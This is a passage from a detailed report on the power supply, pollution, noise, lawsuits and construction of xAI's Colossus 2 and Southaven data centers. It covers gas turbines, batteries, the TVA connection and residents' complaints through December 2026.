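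The limit on new turbines is the most useful of these, but it came late. The last two turbines arrived on July 15, so xAI gave up only further growth. The testing requirement has a bigger gap, because it covers the fourteen cleanest turbines, which produce about a tenth of the power, but not the 55 that rely on water injection. The tests therefore won't show whether those 55 stay within the emission rates xAI has given for them.

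MDEQ and MZX Tech agreed that running the turbines without permits "has not violated Mississippi air permitting requirements", and there is no fine. If xAI breaks one of the conditions for a particular turbine, that turbine stops counting as a mobile source and needs a permit like any other power plant. The threat of losing that status was real in July but weakened on October 30, when Judge Brown held that the turbines weren't mobile sources in the first place.

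xAI described the agreement as "a fixed removal timeline for all 69" turbines, in a statement quoted by Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026). It said it was "rapidly removing" them as its permanent plant came online, and that it was investing in new emission controls for the temporary ones. The timeline is fixed, but "rapidly" is generous for a schedule that gives almost every turbine its full year. Environmental groups told the Memphis Flyer that the order would allow "illegal air pollution into communities" for another year. Whether the pollution is illegal is up to the federal court, but they were right about the length of time.

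Hardiman (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* that xAI had removed the first eleven turbines by August 31. The Clarke County Tribune wrote that xAI had powered down eleven. The two accounts may describe different stages, because the order requires turbines only to stop operating, not to be removed. Eleven also fits the "nearly a dozen" in xAI's October court brief. Lin's count of 69 for that month was probably the total from the order.

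No other turbines had to stop before December 17, so 58 of the 69 were most likely still available in early December, unless xAI had retired some early. The turbines may also be reused elsewhere, since Knuhtsen and colleagues list "relocating mobile turbines" among SpaceX's plans for its new data centers.

### The eight converted jet engines

The permanent plant is supposed to replace the temporary turbines. Its permit covers 41 machines, eight of which are aircraft engines that ProEnergy has rebuilt as generators. xAI had installed all eight by early November, according to *xAI's Jet Engine-Powered Data Center Has Experts Raising The Alarm* (Greenbaum, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting.

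An airliner's engine burns fuel in a central core and uses much of the energy to turn a large fan at the front, which pushes the plane forward. To generate electricity with the engine, a company removes the fan, connects the shaft to a generator and modifies the combustor to burn natural gas. The engines come from retired planes. Greenbaum describes data center companies competing to buy them, presumably because new turbines are hard to get.

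Greenbaum cites federal Energy Information Administration figures showing that similar converted jet engines at Texas data centers produce 48 megawatts each. If xAI's eight do the same, their total capacity is about 384 megawatts, nearly a third of the permanent plant's and more than that of the eleven turbines that stopped in August. It is less clear how much the eight were running. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* says that xAI "is using" them, while Greenbaum says only that xAI has installed them.

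The main complaint is that the permit lets the converted engines emit 25 percent more volatile organic compounds than it allows the plant's other generators. The Tom's Hardware headline applies the 25 percent to "pollutants" generally, but the article mentions only these compounds. They help form ozone, which is already above the federal limit in Southaven. Environmentalists also worry about carbon monoxide. The Southern Environmental Law Center had challenged the permit for the whole plant, but the Permit Board upheld it in November, Ireland reported.

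Regulators choose the best available control for each type of equipment, so one plant can have different limits for different machines. That probably explains the higher limit, but the limit still isn't harmless, because the board let xAI choose a type of turbine that pollutes somewhat more.

The objection to jet engines themselves is weaker. Greenbaum calls them "ramshackle power plants", but most of the temporary turbines in Southaven also have engines derived from aircraft, and they have been running without catalysts. For the same amount of electricity, a converted engine with the catalysts that xAI proposed for the permanent plant should emit far less NOx than a TM2500 with water injection. The neighbors benefit only if the new machines replace the old ones, and xAI can run both until July 2027.

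### What the batteries do

xAI has also been installing more of Tesla's Megapack batteries. A satellite image from July 2026 shows 720 of them at the Memphis hub, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery*, which adds that company and utility executives had called it the largest battery in the country. Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in November that xAI was installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries at Colossus 2. A common Megapack model stores about 3.9 megawatt-hours, so 720 of them would hold about 2.8 gigawatt-hours. Either xAI roughly doubled the battery after July or it is using a larger model.

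One job of these batteries is to protect the power supply from swings in demand during AI training. Thousands of GPUs work through the same training step at the same time. They repeatedly calculate for a moment at high power, then exchange results at much lower power. When a run crashes or pauses to save its progress, they can all drop to low power together.

Gas turbines don't handle sudden changes in demand well. The generator has to spin at a constant speed to keep the electricity at 60 cycles a second. If demand suddenly falls, the turbine is still burning enough gas for the earlier load, so the generator speeds up, and if demand jumps, it slows down. The turbine's controls correct this by changing the fuel supply, but that takes seconds. Large enough swings can damage equipment or make a turbine shut down automatically.

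A battery can switch between charging and discharging in a fraction of a second. Suppose a cluster's demand moves between 250 and 350 megawatts. The turbines can stay at a steady 300 while the battery supplies the extra 50 at the top of each swing and absorbs 50 at the bottom. If each half of the swing lasts one second, the energy involved is very small:

50 megawatts × 1 second = 50 megajoules, or about 14 kilowatt-hours

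That is less than half a percent of what a single Megapack can store. xAI would need a few dozen Megapacks in this example, because each can deliver only one or two megawatts at a time, but they would never come close to running empty. So smoothing alone can't explain a battery of 5.9 gigawatt-hours.

A battery that large could instead run a 1-gigawatt data center for almost six hours. xAI could use it to cover the failure of several turbines, or to stop drawing power from the grid on a very hot afternoon. Its first site, Colossus 1, used batteries similarly on a smaller scale. Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* reported that the site had 150 megawatts of utility power and 150 megawatts of Megapacks as a backup for outages and periods of high demand.

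Colossus 1 could draw 300 megawatts, the sum of those two numbers, for only a few hours at a time, because the batteries first have to charge from the grid or the turbines. They also lose perhaps a tenth or more of the energy in charging and discharging, so over a whole day they slightly increase the amount of electricity xAI needs. But they let the company meet short peaks with fewer turbines running.

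Batteries also make a data center a safer customer for a utility. In 2024, around 60 data centers in Virginia dropped off the grid at once, removing 1,500 megawatts of demand, according to ThinkTennessee (2026). Grid operators had to cut supply quickly to prevent outages. Texas has had similar drops of up to 400 megawatts. A single site drawing a gigawatt could cause a disturbance almost as large as Virginia's, so a utility has good reason to want a big battery between the computers and its lines.

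### The TVA connection

In August 2026, xAI asked TVA to supply more electricity directly to the Colossus 2 campus in Memphis and Southaven, according to Hardiman's *SpaceXAI asks for more power*. TVA mostly sells electricity to local utilities such as MLGW, but it also serves some very large customers directly.

On November 29, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was being connected to TVA at 500,000 volts, which would add almost a gigawatt. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) noted that TVA had given no figure, date or transmission line for the connection, and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 megawatts. The next day, The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reported that the company and TVA were "officially linked".

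There is good evidence, then, that a connection exists. The evidence for its size is Musk's post. The voltage does make his figure plausible. The current needed to carry a gigawatt on a three-phase line, the normal kind for power transmission, is:

1,000,000,000 watts ÷ (1.732 × 500,000 volts) = about 1,155 amps

A 500,000-volt line can carry that comfortably. At the 13,800 volts an M35's generator produces, the same power would take almost 42,000 amps. A company that wanted only 100 megawatts would probably not need a 500,000-volt line. His figure is also within the 260-megawatt to 1.1-gigawatt range MLGW studied for the site in 2025.

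A line may be able to carry more power than TVA has agreed to sell. A customer can build a large connection, start with a small share of its capacity, and get more as the utility adds power plants. TVA may also reserve the right to cut xAI's supply when demand is high. It is unclear from Musk's post whether the gigawatt was available in November or is the most the line will eventually carry.

At a gigawatt, xAI's new connection alone could equal more than a quarter of Memphis's peak demand, which is about 3.5 gigawatts according to Arzani (2026), a talk to the engineering society IEEE about AI data centers and the grid. TVA told The Daily Memphian that the connection shouldn't affect electricity rates or supply in Memphis. The battery makes this more believable, because with 5.9 gigawatt-hours stored, xAI could stop drawing grid power for most of an evening peak and recharge overnight. It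 isn't publicly known whether TVA can require xAI to do this.

It is also unclear which utility serves MACROHARDRR and the other buildings in Mississippi. TVA is the best guess, because xAI's request covered a campus that includes Southaven. MACROHARDRR might not need its own utility account. xAI already sends power across the state line on private cables, so it could take electricity from TVA at one substation and distribute it to all the buildings itself.

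TVA and xAI also haven't made clear who pays for the grid upgrades. A new customer usually pays for the substation and line that connect it, and those costs are easy to assign when the line serves one company. It is harder to assign the cost of any new power plants or stronger lines elsewhere that TVA might need to supply another gigawatt. Unless xAI's contract covers those costs, all TVA customers pay for them through their rates. In March, SpaceX and other companies promised the White House that they would pay for their data centers' electricity. TVA's assurance about rates is consistent with that promise, but it is a prediction about bills and leaves the division of costs unclear.

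### How much power xAI has

This table covers Colossus 2 and the Southaven buildings in early December 2026. Colossus 1 has its own supply.

| Source | Megawatts | What is confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 58 temporary turbines | 1,429 | The state's inventory gives the output. The number left follows from the schedule and the August removals. |
| 8 converted jet engines | About 384 | News reports confirm the installation. The output is an estimate from similar engines in Texas. |
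| 33 other permanent turbines | About 816 when finished | The state has permitted them. The number running isn't public. |
| TVA connection | Almost 1,000 | TVA confirms the connection. The amount comes from Musk alone. |
| Batteries | 0 | Knuhtsen and colleagues report 5,900 megawatt-hours of storage under installation. |

The temporary turbines and converted engines total about 1,800 megawatts. With the gigawatt that Musk says TVA will deliver, the total would be about 2,800 megawatts. In August, Epoch AI (2026) predicted that xAI would install enough power equipment at the site for 1.5 gigawatts of IT power. The supply in the table is large enough for that even if TVA delivers much less than a gigawatt.

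The last temporary turbine has to stop in July 2027. xAI will then have the permanent plant's 1,200 megawatts and whatever it gets from TVA. If TVA supplies a full gigawatt, the total will be 2,200 megawatts, less than Musk's figures imply for December 2026 but more than xAI could generate on its own. If TVA supplies only 100 megawatts, the total will be 1,300, and xAI will have less power for its computers than it had before it retired the temporary turbines.

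xAI may well find another source before then. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that it now builds so fast that the power supply is "often identified mid-flight", after construction of the data center has begun. In Southaven, though, the agreement with the state rules out the quickest source it has used so far, another delivery of turbines on trailers.

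## Pollution, noise and the people living nearby

The Southaven power plant is next to a residential part of the city. Krystal and Kenneth Polk live across Stanton Road from it, in a house that her family has owned for three generations, the Mississippi Free Press reported. In the summer of 2025, workers cut down the trees opposite the house, and then the noise began. The Polks say nobody from the city, the county or xAI warned them. They put their renovation plans on hold.

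The nearest homes are much less than half a mile from the site's fence. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice has said that some families live as close as half a mile away, but she may have meant the distance to the turbines, since the site covers 114 acres.

Many of the people who complain about the plant live in Colonial Hills, which Gaffney describes as a mixed-income neighborhood. Taylor Logsdon bought a house there for $79,000 about 11 years ago. Her husband earns $21 an hour as a landscaper and their mortgage costs about $500 a month, so she doesn't think they can afford to move. Mayor Musselwhite grew up in the same neighborhood. He told residents in January 2026 that it was the last place where he would let anyone's health be put at risk.

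Nine schools and at least ten churches are within three miles of the plant, according to the NAACP. About 39 percent of Southaven's residents are Black, close to the share in Mississippi as a whole. Most residents are Black in neighboring Horn Lake and in Whitehaven, the part of Memphis just across the state line. The Black share of the population is much higher than the national average in all three places, but the argument that Black residents bear an unequal share of the pollution is strongest for Horn Lake and Memphis.

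GXO Logistics had been using the MACROHARDRR warehouse, and dozens of its employees lost their jobs after xAI bought the building, the Mississippi Free Press reported. The newspaper put xAI's initial staff there at 145.

### How much the turbines could emit

The NAACP estimates that the first 27 temporary turbines could emit these amounts each year:

- 1,700 tons of NOx
- 580 tons of carbon monoxide
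- 180 tons of fine particles
- 19 tons of formaldehyde

These are estimates of potential to emit, which assume the plant runs at full power every hour of the year. They are useful for deciding which permit a plant needs but are too high as a measure of what people breathe.

The manufacturer's figures for the M35 provide a rough check on the NOx estimate. With water injection, an M35 emits 0.40 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour. If all thirteen water-injected turbines had that rate, they would emit:

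313,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 0.40 grams = 1.1 billion grams, or about 1,200 tons

The fourteen turbines with catalysts would add only about 60 tons. The resulting total is about a quarter lower than the NAACP's estimate, so it is hard to call that estimate "conservative", as the NAACP does. But the manufacturer's rate is for steady running, and turbines emit more per unit of electricity during startup. Both totals are far above the threshold for a major source.

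The same method gives a rough figure for the 69 turbines that were on the site by July 2026:

| Turbines | Megawatts | NOx, tons a year | Tons per megawatt | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 at Colossus 1 | About 247 | 87 | 0.35 | Permit limit |
| 41 permanent, Southaven | 1,200 | 423 | 0.35 | Permit limit |
| First 27 temporary, Southaven | 495 | About 1,700 | 3.4 | NAACP estimate |
| All 69 temporary, Southaven | 1,702 | About 5,900 | 3.5 | Manufacturer's rate for the M35 |

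For the same capacity, the temporary turbines could emit about ten times as much NOx as the permanent ones. Almost all of the difference comes from the turbines that rely on water injection.

The turbines won't emit 5,900 tons in a year, because the state's agreement retires them in stages. If every turbine ran constantly until its last permitted day, the total from July 2026 to July 2027 would be closer to 4,000 tons.

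According to the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, even the 87 tons of NOx allowed at Colossus 1 would make it one of the largest industrial sources in Shelby County. So the NAACP's claim that the first 27 turbines are probably the largest industrial source of NOx in greater Memphis is plausible. However, cars and trucks, which don't count as industrial sources, are usually a city's main source of NOx.

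### What the thermal images show

No public record shows that anyone has measured the temporary turbines' emissions. The state's July agreement requires tests on only the fourteen cleanest of them. The best public evidence of how much the plant runs comes from thermal cameras, which show whether a machine is hot.

Steve Jones photographed the plant on October 31, 2025, from a flight for the conservation group SouthWings. His thermal image shows nine of the 18 turbines running, and the NAACP identifies those nine as five small turbines and four TM2500s. In late January, Floodlight used a drone and found 15 of 27 running.

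Each image shows half or slightly more than half of the turbines in use, well below the full operation that the emission estimates assume. But two images can't establish a yearly average, and a thermal image doesn't show how hard a turbine is working or what is in its exhaust. Emissions also depend heavily on the type of turbine. At the manufacturer's rate, the four TM2500s from the October image would alone produce about 340 to 390 tons of NOx if they ran all year, not far below the limit for the entire permanent plant.

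Floodlight asked several experts to review its images. One, Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, told Floodlight, "That is a violation of the law." The images are strong evidence that the turbines were running, but whether running them was illegal depends on the permit question in the NAACP's lawsuit. xAI didn't respond to Floodlight's requests for comment, and the EPA declined to answer questions about the turbines.

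### Ozone in the Memphis area

NOx can irritate the lungs directly, but much of the concern about it in Memphis is about ozone. Sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide, and the loose oxygen atom joins an oxygen molecule:

NO₂ + sunlight → NO + O

O + O₂ → O₃

The leftover nitric oxide can destroy ozone again, so fresh exhaust may slightly lower ozone close to the plant. Farther away, organic compounds in the air turn the nitric oxide back into nitrogen dioxide without using up ozone, so ozone builds up. Depending on the wind, people in Memphis or in other Mississippi towns could get more ozone than the plant's immediate neighbors.

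The region had an ozone problem before xAI arrived. In addition to the monitor readings above the federal limit, the number of high-ozone days in DeSoto County has risen since 2019, according to the NAACP. The American Lung Association gave both DeSoto and Shelby counties an "F" for ozone in 2024. Ozone can trigger asthma attacks, and the Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America has named Memphis an asthma capital because of its high rates of emergency room visits and deaths from the disease.

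None of this shows how much ozone the turbines have added. xAI didn't have to study the temporary turbines' effect on ozone because MDEQ had exempted them from permits. The missing analysis matters more because the region's air is already polluted.

### The EmPower health study

The main public estimate of the plant's health effects covers the 41 permanent turbines and was made before xAI had built them. EmPower Analytics Group did the study for the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026), which came out the day before the permit hearing. Environmental health scientist Michael Cork led the work.

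Studies like this one usually have four steps:

1. Take the amount of pollution that the permit would allow.
2. Use a model of winds and chemistry to calculate how much it would raise fine particles in each neighborhood.
3. Combine the increase with the number of residents, their existing rates of illness and death, and the extra risk that earlier research has found per unit of pollution.
4. Put a dollar value on the added illness and deaths.

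Cork's team found that fine particle levels could rise by up to 0.5 micrograms per cubic meter. The largest increases would be in Whitehaven and Westwood in Tennessee and in Horn Lake and Southaven in Mississippi, with smaller ones as far away as Germantown and North Memphis. The team estimated the health damage at $30 million to $44 million a year.

An increase of 0.5 micrograms is about 6 percent of the federal annual limit of 9 micrograms. The Southern Environmental Law Center compares the added risk of death to the average American's yearly risk of dying from drunk driving. That risk is about 4 in 100,000, so 10,000 people with the highest exposure would have one extra death among them every two or three years.

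The estimate of $30 million to $44 million suggests roughly two to four deaths a year across the whole region. This assumes that the study values a prevented death at somewhat more than $10 million, as economists commonly do, and that deaths make up most of the total, as they usually do in such studies. Shannon Samsa, a health care worker who lives in DeSoto County, told Southaven's aldermen in January that "people will die from this". The study supports her claim statistically, although nobody could identify which deaths the plant had caused.

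The law center opposed the permit and paid for the study, which is a reason to check its assumptions. One of them may lead the study to underestimate the damage. The draft permit would allow the 41 permanent turbines to emit nearly 20 tons of fine particles a year. The NAACP estimates 180 tons for the first 27 temporary turbines, nine times as much from a plant less than half the size. Better pollution controls can't easily explain the gap because the catalysts mainly treat gases. The two estimates may count different kinds of particles, or one may be badly wrong. If the permanent turbines emitted particles at the NAACP's rate, they would produce about 440 tons a year, and the health damage would be higher than Cork's team found.

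The study also leaves out the temporary turbines. They could emit more NOx than the permanent ones, and NOx forms fine particles downwind, so the harm during the plant's first two years could be greater than the study suggests. But the permanent turbines probably won't run at full power all year.

MDEQ and xAI answered criticism of the permit by pointing to modeling that showed the plant would meet air quality standards. That result is consistent with the EmPower study, because fine particles can cause some harm below the legal limit, and a small added risk across a million people can mean several deaths. In the NAACP's lawsuit, xAI denies that its turbines have harmed anyone's health. Nobody has published a study of actual illness near the plant that could test this claim.

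On February 25, Steve Cohen, the congressman who represents Memphis, wrote to Brent Mayo of xAI about the study. Cohen (2026) asked the company to publish its emissions data and a full list of its turbines with their permit status. That list would have been useful, because xAI added 42 turbines over the next five months and the public learned the total only at the end of July.

### Two studies of Colossus 1

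Two studies of xAI's first data center found little effect on air quality. Chunrong Jia, an environmental health researcher at the University of Memphis, modeled how the turbines' exhaust would spread and found that it didn't threaten local air quality if xAI's own figures were accurate, according to The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality if company’s claims are*. This kind of model estimates the danger from a given amount of pollution, so it can't show whether the company reported that amount correctly.

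For the second, broader study, researchers combined modeling with satellite data and air monitor readings, and described their work in AM 920 The Answer's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*. They found that the turbines "had not measurably degraded air quality" in the surrounding neighborhoods, and that fine particles had long been a concern there. They said sustained monitoring within the community would have let them examine pollution and its health effects more clearly.

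The second study is better evidence than modeling alone because it used measurements, but a small increase in pollution is hard to detect in air already polluted by roads and factories. The researchers also assumed normal operation and warned that a malfunction or new equipment could change the result.

These studies are reassuring about Colossus 1, but they provide little evidence about Southaven, where the plant is much larger and most of its temporary turbines have weaker controls. Jia also described the land around Colossus 1 as largely vacant, while the Southaven plant has houses across the street.

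### The noise

Jason Haley first heard the turbines while doing yard work in August 2025, and thought a neighbor had left a leaf blower running. He later told the Mississippi Free Press that they made a constant high-pitched hum and a low churning like a hovering airplane. He wears earbuds and runs box fans to drown out the noise, and told WPLN News (2026) that he now has ringing in his ears. Logsdon's children say the noise keeps them awake.

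Haley's decibel meter showed levels from the 40s to the mid-50s, below the roughly 60 decibels of a normal conversation. But the turbines run through the night, so the noise is harder to get away from than a conversation.

Noise experts allow for this with a day-night average, which adds 10 decibels to any sound between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. On the decibel scale, 10 more decibels means ten times the sound energy, so each of the nine night hours counts ten times. For a sound that never changes, the average is higher than the meter reading by:

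10 × log₁₀((15 + 9 × 10) ÷ 24) = 6.4 decibels

In 1974 the EPA identified a day-night average of 55 decibels as the outdoor level that protects people from annoyance and interference with their activities. A constant sound of about 49 decibels, near the middle of Haley's range, reaches that average. This supports his complaint, although the EPA's level is not a legal limit.

Haley opposes the plant and used his own meter, and his readings include any other sound in the area. However, Mayor Musselwhite, one of the project's strongest supporters, has also taken readings and said the levels were often "unacceptable".

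The readings may also understate low-pitched noise. Most meters use A-weighted decibels, which give less weight to low-pitched sounds because human ears are less sensitive to them. A deep hum at 63 hertz is marked down by 26 decibels, so a 70-decibel hum adds only as much to the reading as a 44-decibel sound of medium pitch. Jamie Banks, president of the advocacy group Quiet Communities, told WPLN News that this measure is "just not sufficient" for judging the effect on a community. She pointed out that low-frequency noise travels far and gets through closed windows.

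There is good evidence that long-term noise can harm health. Mathias Basner, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, has played noise to sleeping volunteers in a laboratory. They woke briefly, their heart rate and blood pressure rose, and in the morning they didn't remember waking. The European Union's environment agency attributes more than 60,000 early deaths a year to transport noise.

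Most of this research is about roads, railways and airports, where noise rises and falls. The turbines make a steadier sound, which may disturb sleep differently. Unlike many airports, they also have no quiet hours. Basner thinks more research is needed but argues that officials should act on what they already know, because an answer could take 20 years.

### The sound wall

xAI finished a $7 million sound wall along the east side of the plant in late November 2025. Musselwhite said it lowered the noise, but Haley disagreed. "We make fun of it and say, 'It's the Temu sound wall,'" Logsdon told NBC News, as quoted in Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Keeps Adding Deafening Turbines To Power His Data Centers*. (Temu is an online store known for cheap goods.) In early 2026 there was still no wall at the north end of the site, near the Polks' house.

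The mayor and Haley could both be right, because a wall works best against high-pitched sound, which has short waves. The waves of a 63-hertz hum are about 18 feet long and bend over a barrier much more easily. The wall could therefore have reduced the total reading while leaving the low rumble that people hear indoors.

xAI also promised a $12.8 million earth bank with evergreen plants on it, which the mayor said was expected to make "a tremendous difference". Together the wall and the bank would cost $19.8 million, about a tenth of a percent of the investment announced for Southaven.

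Adding turbines counteracts these measures. Going from 18 turbines to 69 raises the noise level by almost 6 decibels if all of them are running, equally loud and equally far away. The actual increase was probably different, because xAI didn't run every turbine and some models are louder than others. But Haley reported his readings in January, when the plant was much smaller, so they may understate the noise that summer. He told WPLN in August that the noise hadn't improved.

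xAI says the permanent turbines will be quieter, but residents have little other assurance of that, since the air permit doesn't cover noise. City officials had told neighbors that neither the police nor code enforcement could do anything about the noise.

### The noise lawsuit

With no regulator to turn to, residents Haley, Logsdon and Preston Herrington filed a class action against xAI, SpaceX and MZX Tech on June 8, 2026, in the same federal court district where the NAACP sued. All three help lead the Safe and Sound Coalition, the Mississippi Free Press reported. They want to represent people in an area of Southaven and Horn Lake with more than 10,000 residents.

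The residents' lawyers, Miner, Barnhill & Galland, list five claims in *Class Action Lawsuit Against xAI, SpaceX, and MZX Tech Over Alleged Noise* (2026): private nuisance, public nuisance, negligence, negligence per se and negligent infliction of emotional distress. The residents want compensation for lost enjoyment of their homes, distress and lower property values, as well as punitive damages and an order to reduce the noise.

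Private nuisance is the legal claim that best fits the residents' case. It generally means an unreasonable interference with someone's use of their property, so the residents don't have to show that xAI broke a noise rule or lacked an air permit. Replacing the temporary turbines with permitted ones might not end the case if the new ones are also too loud.

xAI can argue that the land was already industrial. Part of the area has had industrial zoning for decades, and Duke Energy developed a gas plant on the same site in the early 2000s, before Haley and Logsdon bought their homes. But that plant had been dormant before xAI arrived. Someone who buys a house near a silent power plant hasn't clearly accepted dozens of turbines running day and night. The argument is weaker still against the Polks, because their house is older than the zoning.

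Negligence per se looks like a harder claim. It normally requires that the defendant broke a law meant to prevent the kind of harm the plaintiff suffered. If the residents rely on the missing air permits, xAI can reply that the Clean Air Act is meant to protect people from dirty air, not noise.

A judge also has to decide whether the claims of so many residents have enough in common for a single case. They all blame the same plant, but the noise at each house depends on its distance from the plant, the wall and the wind, and people can react very differently to the same sound. The judge could limit the class to a smaller area or leave each household to prove its own losses. xAI didn't respond to the Mississippi Free Press's request for comment on the suit.

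### Offers to buy homes

In July, after months of complaints about migraines, ringing ears and lost sleep, the mayor advised homeowners to "consider selling", according to CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights* (2026). They may not be able to find ordinary buyers. Eddie Gossett, who is 76 and lives on the same road as the plant, had told NBC that he "couldn't give my house away with all this noise". Haley has a similar worry about the house he bought 20 years ago.

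xAI then became a possible buyer. In September it offered buyouts to Southaven residents who agreed not to join a lawsuit against it, according to a letter described by Ireland (2026), in *xAI Looks to Buy Out Southaven Residents Who Agree Not to Sue*.

Companies that pay to settle a complaint usually ask for a promise not to sue. For an owner who wants to leave, a fair offer could be better than waiting years for a court ruling. But each agreement leaves xAI with one fewer possible opponent in the noise case, and owners have to decide before they know what a court might award them.

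Whether an offer is fair depends largely on how xAI values the house. If xAI pays only what the house would sell for next to the turbines, the owner bears the loss caused by the noise. Even the price before the turbines arrived might not be enough for a family like Logsdon's, who would need to find another house they could afford on a landscaper's pay. Renters have no house to sell, including the nurse in the NAACP's lawsuit, who wears earplugs to sleep.

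## What had been built by December 2026

xAI had another use for the homes it offered to buy. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that the company was trying to buy hundreds of houses near its sites, partly to quiet the noise complaints and partly to give construction workers a place to live. By the fall of 2026 it had a lot of construction going on. Workers were filling MACROHARDRR with chips, finishing a new data center in Memphis and starting two more in Southaven. In early October, SpaceX offered employees 20 percent extra pay for six-week assignments in Memphis or Southaven, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026).

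### What MACROHARDRR contains

In a post in late October, Musk listed a building called "Macroharder" with 220,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for training. This is almost certainly MACROHARDRR, for which ServerNews gives the same number. ServerNews also lists 330,000 chips for Macrohard, the original Colossus 2 building, and 220,000 for Minihard, the new building next door, but has no separate entry for Macroharder. Musk had also used the spelling "MACROHARDER" in December 2025, a few weeks before he announced the Southaven purchase.

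The NAACP called the building Colossus 3 in its complaint. On November 27, however, Musk gave that name to a planned Arizona campus of up to 6 gigawatts, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026).

The GB300 is a newer version of the GB200 chips in Colossus 2's first cluster. By Epoch AI's conversion, 220,000 of them have the computing power of about 556,000 H100s, more than five times that of the computer Musk switched on in 2024. The 220,000 figure comes from Musk. Outsiders can't count the chips inside a building, but they can check whether it has enough cooling and electricity for that many.

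### A start several months late

The Mississippi Governor's Office said that xAI expected to begin operations in Southaven in February 2026. No public record gives the opening date, but satellite images and Musk's chip counts narrow it down.

On April 6, Epoch AI saw workers just starting on the main cooling equipment for what it calls Building 2. Epoch doesn't name the building, but it is probably MACROHARDRR, a converted warehouse, because Building 3 still had only half a roof in June and so must be new construction. In February, xAI could have run a few racks there with portable coolers and called that "operations", but it almost certainly didn't have a large cluster.

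Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 as a whole had about 440,000 chips by June 15. If Macrohard holds 330,000 of them, this suggests that the other 110,000 were in MACROHARDRR, the only other building ready for them. It is not proof, because Epoch AI based the estimate on cooling equipment, turbines and the expansion plans in SpaceX's filing, and xAI may have installed the cooling before the chips.

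The evidence for September is better. According to Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site, Musk posted on September 25 that Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. The total of 550,000 chips equals Macrohard's 330,000 plus MACROHARDRR's 220,000.

Other reports from that month describe an unfinished building. Strebig listed MACROHARDRR as under construction on September 4, and Heffernan wrote in *Musk and Colossus* (2026) on September 17 that xAI was still filling it with chips. Those reports don't rule out an earlier start, since xAI could run part of the building while workers filled the rest.

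Most likely, part of MACROHARDRR started operating around June and all 220,000 chips were in place by late September. If so, partial operation began about four months late, and the full building was about seven months late. Some of the chips Anthropic began renting in June could then be in Southaven.

Seven months is a long delay compared with the 67 days xAI had allowed itself, but the project was still fast for the industry. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months for a stage of construction that xAI finished in six months at Colossus 2. MACROHARDRR had 220,000 chips about nine months after its purchase.

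### Minihard, Gun Range and Spam

The original plan had three data centers. Three more followed within a year:

| Building | Purpose | Chips | Construction time | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACROHARDRR, Southaven | Training | 220,000 | About 9 months from purchase to full | Probably June to September 2026 |
| Minihard, Memphis | Unclear | 220,000 | About 5 months | Probably from October 2026 |
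| Gun Range, Southaven | Training | About 210,000 | About 4 months, planned | End of November, planned |
| Spam, Southaven | Inference | About 210,000 | Unclear | December, planned |

The chip counts for Gun Range and Spam assume an even split, because ServerNews gives only their combined total of about 420,000 GB300s.

Minihard is the new building at 5414 Tulane Road. Its building permit covers 312,000 square feet, about 40 percent of MACROHARDRR's floor space, but it should hold as many chips. xAI could design Minihard around racks of chips and their cooling pipes from the start, whereas MACROHARDRR's developer designed that building for trucks and pallets.

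On September 25, Musk said that another 220,000 GB300s would start running the following week. The number and date fit Minihard. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reported that all 660,000 chips Musk planned to add by the end of the year would go into Minihard, but that is three times what the building should hold. In August, Epoch AI estimated that Building 3, which is probably Minihard, would be complete in late February 2027. If xAI kept to Musk's schedule, it beat that estimate by almost five months.

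Gun Range is the former police and fire training ground that Southaven traded to xAI. ServerNews describes two one-story buildings there on about 56 acres. Spam is a one-story warehouse on about 53 acres, named for the canned meat once stored there. xAI is converting it into a data center. Harress describes it as a Spam factory, but a warehouse seems more likely because xAI would have trouble converting a meat factory by December.

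Around the start of November, Musk wrote that he had walked the whole site at midnight and again in the morning, and that Gun Range was "tracking to be operational by end of November". No public report confirms that it opened by then.

Based on the construction dates, that deadline was tight but possible to meet. Knuhtsen and colleagues put Gun Range's construction time at about four months. They also write that no data hall had started going up at xAI's newest sites by September 14, eleven weeks before the deadline. Four months from September 1, when Southaven's aldermen approved the design, would be the start of January, but work on the land had begun before the vote.

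### Building without stormwater permits

MDEQ was meeting with MZX Tech on July 15 about permits for construction in Southaven when "it became apparent" that construction had already begun, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026). State inspectors visited the next day and confirmed it. The work had affected about 30 acres.

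A large construction site needs a permit because rain washes soil, debris and chemicals off bare ground and into streams. Builders normally put up barriers to hold back the dirt and protect the storm drains. Inspectors found that xAI had taken "no steps" to protect the drains at the training ground, which borders Horn Lake Creek. They also found "no controls around storm inlets" at MACROHARDRR.

MDEQ sent two notices of violation on August 10, each with a possible fine of up to $25,000 a day. SpaceX told investors in October that the total could reach $6.1 million and that it was negotiating a single settlement with the state. At the maximum rate, $6.1 million equals 244 days of violations. ServerNews reports that the amount covers three sites, which would average about 81 days each. MDEQ declined to confirm the amount to Daily Press.

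The fine is too small to change xAI's plans, since Google alone pays SpaceX about five times that amount every day. But the case weakens xAI's best defense in the air pollution dispute, that it asked the state before it installed anything, because MDEQ says that this time xAI started building before it asked.

### Why an inference building needs a simpler network

xAI plans to use Gun Range for training and Spam for inference, and the two jobs need very different wiring.

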